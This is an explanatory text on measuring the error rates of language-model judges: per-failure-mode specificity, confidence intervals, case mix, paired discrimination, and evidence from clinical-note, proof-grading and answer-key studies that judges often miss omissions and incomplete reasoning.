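Only 71 of the 126 complete omissions passed, compared with 114 of the 151 partial ones. Of the 55 complete omissions that failed, 29 failed because the fact still appeared somewhere in the note and 28 because the note read unnaturally, with some failing for more than one reason. Some failures occurred because the target combined several facts, such as a patient's whole surgical and medical history. A tester who planted omissions by deleting a sentence and skipped the panel would probably mislabel many notes.

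The finished set has 298 omissions and 202 added or altered statements. All the additions and alterations and 113 of the omissions come from an earlier version of the set, while the other 185 omissions are new. Comparing the two kinds of error therefore partly compares construction methods. Judges found omissions much harder to detect than additions and alterations, and the gap was slightly wider when only the new omissions were counted.

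### Agreeing on how serious an omission is

Fox and colleagues also graded how much each omission mattered. Two models that graded the same 171 details agreed on 66% of them. The team corrected this figure for chance with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each grader assigned grades at random but used each grade as often as it actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two models had a kappa of 0.177, which implies that they would have agreed about 59% of the time by chance.

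The team then wrote a rubric. An omission is "critical" if it could plausibly change what the next clinician does, or if it removes a safeguard such as an allergy warning. It is "supporting" if it only weakens the record, and "peripheral" otherwise. A grader who is unsure between two grades picks the lower one. With this rubric, kappa rose to 0.662.

The rubric does not account for the whole increase. The first two graders were successive versions of one company's model, while the second two came from different companies and graded a larger set of 683 details. When the team added the rubric to the original, harder design, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56, still a large improvement.

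Grades that models agree on can still be wrong. A physician on the team graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades. Of the seven facts that the models had graded critical, the physician gave that grade to only three. Agreement was closer when a clinician from outside the study used the rubric to grade findings from a related audit, matching 9 of 12 grades exactly and missing the other three by one grade.

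### Labels from software

For mathematics and logic, a formal proof checker can supply some of the labels. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have a model write each step of a proof twice, in ordinary language and in the formal language Lean. Lean checks the formal step, and the result becomes the label for the ordinary one. If the formal step fails, a further stage determines whether the mathematics is wrong or only the syntax. The team labelled 10,634 proofs this way, more than experts could practically read.

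The weak point is the translation into a formal statement, because a model can produce a valid formal proof of a weaker or different statement, and an expert then has to notice the mismatch. Gonzalez and colleagues considered Lean for their university-level proofs but chose human experts, partly for this reason. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) supplemented a model's review of translated statements with numerical tests and a check for statements that are true only because their conditions can never hold. Their method caught errors that model judges had missed, and experts who reviewed the results also found faulty translations in existing datasets.

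Translation is easier when the problem started out in formal logic. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generated logic puzzles from formal statements and combined a translating model with Prover9, an automatic theorem prover. This combination agreed with human experts on 95.2% of whole proofs. The best model judge agreed with them on 83.9%, even when given a reference answer.

A proof checker can't replace experts for the other two attributes, though. It rejects every gap, even one a competent reader could fill, and it can't assess whether "certainly" was too strong.

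Other software also makes labelling errors. Mahmud labelled chip designs by simulation and found that 6 of the 120 "faulty" ones were equivalent to the correct versions and had failed because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half the bugs that the reviewers had apparently missed. Mahmud found them by inspecting designs that had only just failed the simulation. If a tester rechecks only the labels that the judge disagrees with, the corrections can only raise the judge's score.

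Someone should also read the responses. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test set in which a length limit had cut off some generated responses. This created a false effect, and larger samples, replication and two other checks made it look more convincing. The researchers found the fault when they read the raw text.

### Controls

A few extra responses can show whether the judge is reacting to something other than the quality of the reasoning:

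| Control | Right verdict | Likely cause of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, by an unusual route | Accept | The judge expects the standard solution |
| Correct and terse | Accept | It treats length as completeness |
| Correct but hesitant ("I think this is right") | Accept | It treats tone as correctness |
| Empty, or only "I have solved the problem" | Reject | It isn't grading the content |

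Unusual but correct responses are important controls because judges sometimes reject them. Mahmud's reviewers rejected correct designs for not meeting timing or coding style requirements that weren't in the specification. Wu and colleagues' puzzles are a good source of these controls because each has 2 to 19 valid derivations. For terse controls, an expert has to confirm that the shortened response is still complete. It's best to report all controls separately from the ordinary correct responses, since combining them would change the measured sensitivity.

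### How many responses are enough

Suppose a judge rejects 18 of 20 incomplete responses. Its specificity for that failure mode seems to be 0.90, but 20 responses leave a lot of room for luck. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates for an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ responses:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

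With $z = 1.96$, the 95% interval for 18 of 20 is about 0.70 to 0.97, while for 90 of 100 it is about 0.83 to 0.94. Even a perfect record on a few items is weak evidence. The physician on Fox's team agreed with the panel on all six rejected pairs that the team submitted for review, but the interval for six out of six starts at 0.61.

Each failure mode needs enough examples of its own, because a large total doesn't make the estimate for a mode with few examples more precise. The judge in the invented example accepts 70% of incomplete responses and 45% of overconfident ones. With 20 of each, the intervals would be 48% to 85% and 26% to 66%, so the tester couldn't be sure which flaw the judge handles worse. With 100 of each, they are 60% to 78% and 36% to 55%, and the difference is clear. Correct responses also need their own count, as in the calibration sets of Lee and colleagues. The best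 division of labels between correct and flawed responses depends on how the tester will use the rates.

These calculations assume that the responses are independent. Several responses to one problem usually aren't, since a judge that misunderstands the problem may misjudge all of them. If $m$ responses share each problem and the judge's errors on them have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ responses are worth only about $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With five responses per problem and a correlation of 0.3, 100 responses are worth about 45. Labelling one response to each of 100 problems is therefore better than labelling five responses to each of 20.

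### Splitting the set

The tester needs labelled responses for the examples in the judge's prompt, for development (improving the prompt and choosing the threshold), and for the final test. All responses to one problem, including twins, should serve only one of these purposes. Otherwise the judge may do well on the test because its prompt already contains the solution to the problem, or a correct twin of the response. RGDT-Bench and *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of psychological risks in conversations with AI, both follow this rule. The study grouped related examples by their underlying test case, chose thresholds on 70% of the human-labelled responses, and kept the other 30% for the final evaluation.

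The prompt needs only a handful of examples, but they should contain similar numbers of accepted and rejected responses. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) changed the balance of the examples while keeping the graded answers the same. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge became so lenient that measured accuracy rose by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. An equal skew towards rejection had no comparable effect.

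Testers should use the test portion once, after the prompt and threshold are final. Suppose a tester compares 20 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on the same 100 test responses. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best prompt will typically score about 95% by luck. Similar prompts share some errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but the tester can't tell how much smaller without fresh responses.

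Fox and colleagues set aside 47 consultations before starting an automatic search for better prompts, and never used them in the search. They acknowledge that they ran many other analyses on those consultations without adjusting for how many they ran. A tester who expects to revise the judge several times can divide the test portion in advance and use a new part for each version. In the invented example, all 400 responses belong to the test portion, so the prompt examples and development responses are additional.

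## Measuring error rates for each failure mode

The judge in the invented test accepted 123 of the 300 flawed responses, for a pooled specificity of 0.59. That average covers three very different results:

| Flawed responses | Accepted | Rejected | Specificity | 95% interval | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step | 8 | 92 | 0.92 | 0.85 to 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Incomplete | 70 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.40 | 0.22 |
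| Overconfident | 45 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.64 | 0.47 |
| All | 123 | 177 | 0.59 | 0.53 to 0.64 | 0.51 |

The sensitivity is 0.92 in every row because each J is calculated from the same 100 correct responses and one kind of flawed response. The judge accepts 92% of correct responses and 70% of incomplete ones, so its acceptance is weak evidence that a response is complete.

J is also uncertain because it combines two estimates. For incomplete responses, it plausibly lies between 0.11 and 0.32, so the judge does react to gaps in reasoning, but weakly.

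The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, because the more familiar method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors works badly on small test sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the familiar method's "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a judge rejects 20 flawed responses out of 20, that method's interval shrinks to a single point at 100%.

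### How the case mix changes the pooled rate

The test set contains equal numbers of the three flaws, but real traffic probably doesn't. Suppose 80% of real flaws are incomplete responses and the other two kinds make up 10% each. The pooled specificity is then

$$0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.1 \times 0.92 + 0.1 \times 0.55 \approx 0.39$$

J falls from 0.51 to 0.31, although the judge has not changed. It would now accept about 613 of 1,000 flawed responses instead of 410. If 80% of the flaws were wrong steps instead, the specificity would be 0.82 and J would be 0.74. Two testers could therefore publish very different figures for the same judge, each correct for its own test set.

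Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test developed on high-risk patients typically misses a larger share of sick people when doctors use it on a lower-risk population. One reason is that severe disease is easier to detect, as *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* notes in a study of stomach infections.

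The mix of errors can also vary within a failure mode. If the incomplete responses in the test set mostly omit a whole case, while those in real traffic mostly fail to check a theorem's conditions, the figure of 0.30 may not apply there. Separate rates for each mode reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

To predict a pooled rate for real traffic, the tester weights the separate rates by the proportions in a random sample. The result is only as precise as the rate for the most common flaw. With the 80% mix, the 95% interval for the specificity of 0.39 is about 0.31 to 0.46, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 100 incomplete responses. Labelling more wrong steps would hardly narrow it. (This interval treats the proportions as known. Uncertainty about them would widen it.)

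### Fourteen judges that accepted almost everything

A real judge's sensitivity and specificity can differ by as much as the invented judge's did on incomplete responses. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues tested 14 language models as judges of programming feedback in *Beyond Consensus* (October 2025). Each model wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and then all 14 judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models.

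Most of the judges recognised over 96% of valid feedback but under 25% of invalid feedback. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% has a J of 0.21. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, that judge would still agree with the experts 90.7% of the time, though a judge that accepted everything would agree 92.5% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity, 53.5%, and the lowest sensitivity, 83.8%. Its J of 0.37 is clearly better, but its accuracy on the same mix of feedback would be only about 82%, so a developer who chose by accuracy would pick a more lenient judge.

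The judges also shared many mistakes. More than a quarter of the invalid items were missed by all 14 judges, and only 2% were caught by every judge. This limits how much a vote among judges can help, although Jain and colleagues got better results by letting a minority veto an acceptance, and better still by correcting the average scores with a regression.

The experts distinguished two kinds of invalid feedback. In 362 cases the suggestion was incorrect, and in 91 it referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. The headline rate pools the two, so it doesn't show whether the judges were equally bad at catching both. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that how well a judge catches invalid feedback may depend on the type of error.

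Another 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, mostly because the judge's output didn't fit the required format. Counting missing verdicts as rejections makes a judge look stricter than it is. Dropping them can also distort the error rates if judges more often fail to give a valid verdict on difficult responses. A tester can avoid both problems by reporting the share of missing verdicts for each failure mode.

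These models date from 2025 or earlier and were checking feedback on short programs, so the exact rates are unlikely to hold for a newer judge reading proofs.

### Why averages flatter judges

A judge can rank models almost perfectly while making many mistakes on individual responses. The invented judge's acceptance rate rises linearly with a model's share of correct responses, so with enough responses per model, the correlation between the judge's averages and the true averages approaches 1. This holds for any judge with a J above 0, however small, if its error rates are the same for every model.

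Chance affects each model's average more when there are fewer responses. Suppose the models' true accuracies average 50%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The invented judge's averages would correlate with a perfect grader's at about 0.88 with 30 responses per model and 0.98 with 300. The judge would accept 41% of flawed responses in both cases.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) compares an AI judge with human experts on IMO-Bench, a set of Google DeepMind benchmarks built around the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts and the judge, ProofAutoGrader, which is built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the same proofs by 14 public models. The models' average grades from the experts and from ProofAutoGrader had a correlation of 0.96 on 30 basic problems and 0.93 on 30 advanced ones. Across 170 of the company's internal systems, the correlation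 on the advanced problems was 0.87.

For single proofs, the same team released IMO-GradingBench, a collection of 1,000 proofs with human grades. A judge sorts each proof into one of four categories: correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The categories are roughly equal in size, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best model in November 2025, OpenAI's o3, was right 54.0% of the time.

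The two tests differ in the information given to the grader as well as in averaging. ProofAutoGrader had a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem, while the models on IMO-GradingBench had only the problem and the proof. Luong and colleagues attribute the gap to both differences.

Later results suggest that averaging accounts for much of it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, ran ProofAutoGrader itself on the 1,000 single proofs, and it was right only 56.1% of the time. A version improved by their self-modifying software reached 60.1%. In October 2026, Ospanov and colleagues measured how much a reference solution and marking scheme help models grade their 48 olympiad solutions with planted errors. With both, every model scored below 0.70 on a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, compared with 0.76 between two experts.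 Without them, the best score was 0.53. The extra material raised scores by only 0.06 on average, and some smaller models did worse with it because they couldn't follow the reference solution.

Judges do much better when they only have to accept or reject. ProofAutoGrader most often confused "partly correct" with "incorrect", which makes no difference if the judge rejects both. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) asked judges for a simple verdict on IMO-GradingBench and counted only full marks as correct. Without reference solutions, GPT-5.2 accepted about 5% of the flawed proofs. But every judge in that comparison rejected at least 14% of the correct proofs, so GPT-5.2's J was at most 0.81. A newer judge may do better, so its error rates need to be measured separately.

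High correlations can also hide a bias against strong models. In *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory benchmark, GPT-4o and human experts judged the same proofs. GPT-4o accepted 82% of GPT-5's proofs and the experts accepted 81%. For the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 36% and 21%. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.80 would produce both of GPT-4o's acceptance rates without favouring the weaker model, because that model wrote more flawed proofs for the judge to accept by mistake. The close agreement on GPT-5 is therefore poor evidence that the judge can recognise a flawed proof.

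Averages are a reasonable test if the judge is only used to rank models. If it will filter responses or supply training rewards, each verdict matters, so the tester needs the error rates on individual responses.

### Choosing a metric

Here is the invented judge on three test sets. In the first two, the three kinds of flaw are equally common.

| Metric | 25% correct, equal flaws | 90% correct, equal flaws | 25% correct, 80% of flaws incomplete |
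|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| F1, acceptance as positive | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| F1, rejection as positive | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Kappa | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. It leaves out the flawed responses that the judge correctly rejects, so it changes when the tester swaps which verdict counts as positive. On the second test set, the same verdicts give an F1 of either 0.94 or 0.51, depending on that choice.

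Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranks judges in the same order as Youden's J statistic. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy partly because, unlike F1, it treats both verdicts alike. They tested the recommendation by simulating 100,000 choices among three judges that each ranked five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked the models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 (the average of the two F1 scores), 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

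The simulated judges had error rates drawn at random from 0 to 100%, so many were worse than guessing. Real candidate judges are usually more alike, and the advantage could be larger or smaller for them. The simulation also assumed that each judge makes errors at the same rates for every model.

Balanced accuracy is a good way to choose between judges when accepting flawed reasoning and rejecting correct reasoning are equally harmful, but it doesn't show which error a judge makes more often. When Naik and colleagues compared small open models with frontier models, the small models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often on average, while the two groups' average rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. The small models' lower balanced accuracy therefore came almost entirely from missed flaws.

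Balanced accuracy also depends on the case mix, as the last column of the table shows. The invented judge has a balanced accuracy of 0.92 on wrong steps, 0.74 on overconfident responses and 0.61 on incomplete ones. A tester should report these three figures separately, along with the sensitivity, and combine them only with weights that reflect real traffic.

AUC has the same limitation, because the pooled AUC is the average of the AUCs for the separate failure modes, weighted by how common each mode is. But AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can show that a lenient judge's scores contain more information than its verdicts.

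If the test set contains twins, the tester can also measure paired discrimination. Fox and colleagues define this as how often the judge gives the flawed version a lower score than its own correct twin, with 0.5 equivalent to a coin flip. It is a sensitive measure, but it can make a judge look more useful than it is. Take three pairs:

| Pair | Score of correct version | Score of flawed version |
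|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The flawed version scores lower every time, so paired discrimination is perfect. The AUC, which compares every correct version with every flawed one, is only 6/9, or 0.67. No threshold gives a J above 0.33, because the flawed version of A outscores the correct versions of B and C. In use, the judge sees only one version of a response, and score differences between problems can outweigh the effect of the flaw. Good paired discrimination shows that the judge's scores respond to a flaw, while AUC and J show whether a user could act on those scores.

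### Repeated runs

A judge can give different verdicts on the same response, so one run may not be representative. Naik and colleagues ran each judge three times on every proof and measured how often all three verdicts matched. For Qwen3.5-35B on one dataset, they matched on 76.8% of proofs, so nearly a quarter received mixed verdicts. Verdicts are less likely to all match when there are more runs, so this figure is hard to interpret without the number of runs. A high figure also doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since a judge that accepts every proof would score 100%.

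Repeated runs help to show whether errors are random or systematic. The invented judge accepts 70% of incomplete responses. It might accept the same 70 every time, or it might accept each of the 100 with a probability of 0.7. Now suppose the tester runs it three times and accepts a response only if all three runs do:

| Errors | Sensitivity | Specificity on incomplete responses | J |
|---|---|---|---|
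| The same every run | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Independent between runs | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

Real judges fall somewhere in between. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule and varies the number of runs. Each added run can only turn acceptances into rejections, so specificity tends to rise and sensitivity to fall. With a majority vote, added runs can change the verdict in either direction. In experiments by Ospanov and colleagues, a majority vote over 16 runs improved agreement with the experts by only about 5% over a single run, partly because the researchers had set the models to vary little between runs.

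The tester should measure error rates using the same procedure as the deployed system. If that system takes one verdict per response, the tester should measure the error rates of single runs and average them over several runs to reduce noise. If it takes the majority verdict from five runs, each set of five counts as one verdict.

### Resampling by problem

Treating three runs on the same 100 responses as 300 independent tests makes the intervals too narrow, as *evalci* (2026), the documentation of a statistical software library, warns. Treating several responses to one problem as independent has the same effect.

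A bootstrap that resamples whole problems accounts for both. Suppose a test set covers 80 problems. The tester draws 80 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps every response and run for each problem drawn. The tester then recalculates all the rates and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each rate is its interval. Because each draw keeps correct and flawed versions together, J can be given an interval in the same way. Fox and colleagues use this method to resample whole consultations.

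A formula gives a similar result for a single rate. For accept-or-reject verdicts, the clustered standard error in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) simplifies to

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\left(a_c - n_c\,\bar s\right)^2}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of responses to problem $c$, $a_c$ is the number of those the judge accepts, $\bar s$ is the overall acceptance rate, and $n$ is the total number of responses. Suppose the 100 incomplete responses consist of five for each of 20 problems, and the judge accepts all five for 14 problems and none for the other six. The ordinary standard error, which ignores this grouping, is 0.046. The formula gives 0.102, the same as for 20 independent responses, so the margin of error grows from 9 to 20 percentage points.

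Neither method works well when the test set has very few problems. Bowyer and colleagues found that the formula's intervals are still too narrow in that case, and they recommend a Bayesian model that estimates how much the problems differ.

### Rejections for the wrong reason

In the invented test, the judge rejected 8 of the 100 correct responses, so it must sometimes raise mistaken objections. If it raised them equally often against incomplete responses, about 8 of its 30 rejections of those responses might have nothing to do with the missing part. Calculating J corrects for this on average by subtracting the rejection rate for correct responses, but it doesn't identify which rejections were sound.

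To check whether the judge rejected a response for the right reason, the tester compares its written reason with the expert's. If the judge rejects 30 of 100 incomplete responses but names the missing step, case or condition in only 18, it has identified the gap in 18% of them. It makes sense to report this figure beside the specificity of 0.30. When a response has several flaws, the comparison also shows which failure mode to count the rejection under.

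Checking whether a judge found the actual error matters most for strict judges. Naik and colleagues found that with a demanding step-by-step prompt, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but also rejected many more correct ones. The verdicts didn't show whether the judges had found the errors, so the researchers had GPT-5 Mini describe the error in each of 140 flawed proofs, using a correct proof and the grading rubric. Another model then compared these descriptions with the judges' reasons. With a set of 12 prompts, GPT-OSS-20B flagged an error in 137 of the 140 proofs, but only about 85% of those errors matched the description. The researchers checked only 15 of the descriptions by hand, so some may be wrong.

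A judge that lists many objections may include the right one by luck. Barkallah and colleagues therefore count the false errors the judge reports per proof, as well as the share of real errors it finds. They also record how often it finds every error in a proof. Some "false" errors may be real ones that the labeller missed, particularly in their set of published papers, where the labels cover only errors that the papers' authors had disclosed. An expert should read a sample of the objections that match no labelled error before counting them against the judge.

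## How well judges detect incomplete reasoning

The judge in the invented test accepts 8% of responses with a wrong step and 70% of incomplete ones. Real judges are also much worse at detecting missing content than wrong content, and some do worse on omissions than the invented judge. This matters most where omissions are common. Fox and colleagues cite three human audits of clinical notes written by AI products, in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors.

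### Clinical notes with one planted error

The most direct comparison uses Fox and colleagues' 500 pairs of clinical notes. The team gave a judge a consultation transcript and one note, and varied the judge in three ways. It checked only whether the transcript supported everything in the note, or also whether the note left out anything important. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It ran either once or eight times. All eight combinations used the same GPT-family model.

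Paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, so every design usually scored the flawed note below the correct version. On omissions, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, where 0.50 is chance.

Here is how three of the eight designs did on single notes, next to their paired results:

| Judge | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Sensitivity | Specificity on omissions | J on omissions |
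|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks support only, yes/no, one run | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Also checks completeness, yes/no, eight runs | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Also checks completeness, score, eight runs | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The design with the best paired results rejected only 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the correct ones. The yes/no design in the middle row rejected more of both kinds of note. Even its ten-point difference between the two rates could be chance, because the difference was less than two standard errors when Fox and colleagues took one majority verdict per note across three repetitions. The AUC was between 0.50 and 0.58 for all eight designs, so a different threshold would have helped little. The invented judge, with a J of 0.22 on incomplete responses, is better than any of them.

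The best design was somewhat better at detecting omissions of critical facts than of peripheral ones (paired discrimination of 0.68 versus 0.57). Whether the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note made a larger difference. Paired discrimination was 0.69 when the team had removed every trace of the fact and 0.53 when a second full statement of it remained.

The judge seems right to accept some of the notes that still state the omitted fact elsewhere, which arguably aren't deficient. But Fox and colleagues point out that in 55 of 61 such pairs the remaining statement was under a different heading, where a clinician might not look. These pairs are also only a fifth of the omissions. Even when the fact was removed completely, the best design scored 0.69, lower than the worst design scored on added facts.

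Other judges showed the same pattern. The production judge at Composo, the lead author's company, had a paired discrimination of 0.89 on added or altered facts and 0.52 on omissions. A prompt the team wrote specifically to catch omissions, with eight worked examples, scored 0.75 and 0.64, respectively. Its gap is smaller than the production judge's mostly because it was worse at catching added or altered facts. The exceptions were judges that first list the facts in the transcript and then check each one, and a later section covers them.

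Fox and colleagues also tested their best design on MEDEC, a set of medical texts in which physicians had labelled wrong statements. At a sensitivity of 0.90, it rejected 51% of the flawed texts, with a J of 0.41 and an AUC of 0.81. This supports the finding that the judge can detect wrong content, although the task is a little different because MEDEC has no transcripts. No comparable outside labels exist for omissions, so the omission results depend on the team's own lists of what a complete note must contain.

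The judges also had to answer without reasoning first, and each answer was limited to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Fox and colleagues chose these limits to match what companies can afford when they check large numbers of notes.

### Missing entries in answer keys

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in a non-medical task. Their answer keys were 240 lists of words that share a meaning, taken from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary. They made two altered versions of each list, one with two wrong words added and one with two right words deleted. Models reviewed the original and both altered versions and suggested what to remove or add.

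| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words recovered | Additions suggested per intact key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The largest model recovered more of the missing words, but it also suggested five times as many additions to keys that needed none. Some of those suggestions may have been good, since WordNet doesn't list every synonym.

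To remove that doubt, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with lists of 15 words and a mechanical rule, such as "contains a double letter". The key was supposed to contain every word that satisfied the rule. The reviewer, GPT-5.1, could see the full list, so it only had to scan those words to find a missing entry. It caught 94% of the wrong entries and recovered 64% of the missing ones, which looks much better, but it also suggested removals from 64% of the intact keys and additions to 54% of them.

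Subtracting these false alarms gives a quantity like J, which was 0.30 for wrong entries and 0.09 for missing ones (95% interval −0.01 to 0.20). GPT-5.1 may therefore have been no more likely to find a missing entry than to suggest an unnecessary one. This measure is strict, because the reviewer gets credit only for naming the right word, while any change to an intact key counts against it. But it is equally strict for both kinds of error, so this doesn't explain the difference between them.

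A tester who counted only the omissions that GPT-5.1 found would have missed the problem. Reviewers of real clinical notes also seem to raise many doubtful objections about missing content. In Fox and colleagues' companion audit of commercial products, a review panel upheld 32% of suspected wrong doses but only 6% of suspected omissions. Some of the rejected suspicions may have been correct, because the panel could miss omissions too.

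Repeated review can increase the share of an answer key's errors that are missing entries, because each round removes some wrong entries but leaves most of the gaps. Chen and colleagues describe a production system with 43,227 scored items that used this kind of review. In its answer keys, missing entries outnumbered wrong ones by ten to one. This evidence is only suggestive, because the count relied on model judges and the keys may have lacked entries from the start.

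### Gaps in proofs

Studies of proof grading rarely report gaps separately from false steps, so they are better evidence of how lenient judges are than of which flaws they miss. Gonzalez and colleagues had seven judges grade more than 1,300 university-level proofs by five models. Experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8% of the proofs that experts failed, and GPT-5.2 Pro, the least lenient judge, accepted 38.0%. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1% of all the proofs, which implies a sensitivity of about 0.91 and a J of about 0.53.

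Many of the failed proofs were nearly right, especially in analysis, where models often wrote proofs with a sound structure and a few subtle but fatal gaps. Experts commonly deducted half to three quarters of the marks when a proof used an advanced theorem to skip its central derivation, or when it assumed that a graph was finite so that an induction would end. According to Gonzalez and colleagues, judges often gave such proofs partial credit for their persuasive structure. Appearance may also have had a small effect, since two of the seven judges showed a weak correlation between generosity and the amount of mathematical typesetting in the proof, though GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

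Judges were more lenient than experts in some fields and stricter in others. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 higher than the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues think the experts accepted standard steps that a proof left implicit, while these judges marked proofs down for omitting them.

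Ospanov and colleagues planted flaws in olympiad solutions. Some were gaps, such as applying a lemma without justifying it, and others were faults like imprecise notation. All 20 models had lower agreement scores than the experts, but the scores combine all the flaws, so we can't tell from them whether the models missed unjustified lemmas more often than other errors.

Some systems built specifically for grading do better. Gonzalez and colleagues note that two of them, ProofGrader and RefGrader, have reached high correlations with human graders on olympiad proofs. A system can correlate highly with human graders and still overlook gaps, especially if incomplete proofs are a minority or usually have other faults too.

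### Why judges miss gaps

A judge might accept incomplete reasoning because an omission leaves no text to examine, because the judge supplies the missing part itself, or because it notices the gap and considers it acceptable. The reason may vary between verdicts by the same judge.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models struggle to notice missing text in *AbsenceBench*. They gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub. A simple program could do this perfectly, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, averaged an F1 of 71%.

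Three of the models also did the reverse task, finding lines that the researchers had inserted. On poems, all three found inserted lines with scores of about 99.5%. For missing lines, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.5%, Llama 4 Maverick 32.8% and GPT-4.1-mini 30.2%. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the inserted lines came from the Harry Potter books, and a sentence about Hogwarts stands out in a poem even without the original to compare it with.

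Fu and colleagues then put a placeholder reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted one:

| Model | Average F1, no placeholder | With placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5% | 52.1% |

A row of underscores helped Claude almost as much, but helped the other two models less. Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on other parts of its input as it processes each part. A deleted line leaves no position in the edited copy for the model to attend to, and the placeholder supplies one.

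The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. The placeholder also shows where each gap is and how many there are, which would make the task easier for almost any reader. Claude scored 91% on number sequences with no placeholder, so attention doesn't make absences impossible to detect. Fu and colleagues also tested only deleted text, with the original available for comparison, while a judge looking for a missing step in a proof usually has no complete version.

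Fu and colleagues also found that models did worse on poems and number sequences when fewer lines were missing. They suggest that a model can more easily reproduce one long missing passage than many separate lines. The result is discouraging for judges because a nearly complete response often has just one gap, although the tests don't show how well the result carries over to reasoning.

Chen and colleagues give a more general reason that doesn't depend on how language models work. A reviewer can check an entry in an answer key just by asking whether it is correct, but has to think of a missing entry to notice that it's missing. Even a reviewer who could judge every entry perfectly couldn't rule out a gap without considering all the candidates or knowing how many entries there should be. The same applies to the proof about n³ − n that omits remainder 2. Every sentence in it is true, and the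 judge will notice the gap only if it lists the possible remainders itself.

If this explanation is right, judges should do better when they have a list of what the response must contain. But a reference solution and a marking scheme helped Ospanov and colleagues' judges only slightly. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the improvement was measured across all types of flaw together and the judges still had to give a single overall grade.

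Sometimes the judge thinks of the missing part and credits the response with it. Wu and colleagues describe a logic puzzle with a rule that "operational" and "dispensers" together imply "controlled". One model cited the two facts and concluded "controlled" without citing the rule. The theorem prover Prover9 rejected this step because the conclusion doesn't follow from the two facts alone. The language-model judges accepted it, presumably because they had supplied the rule themselves.

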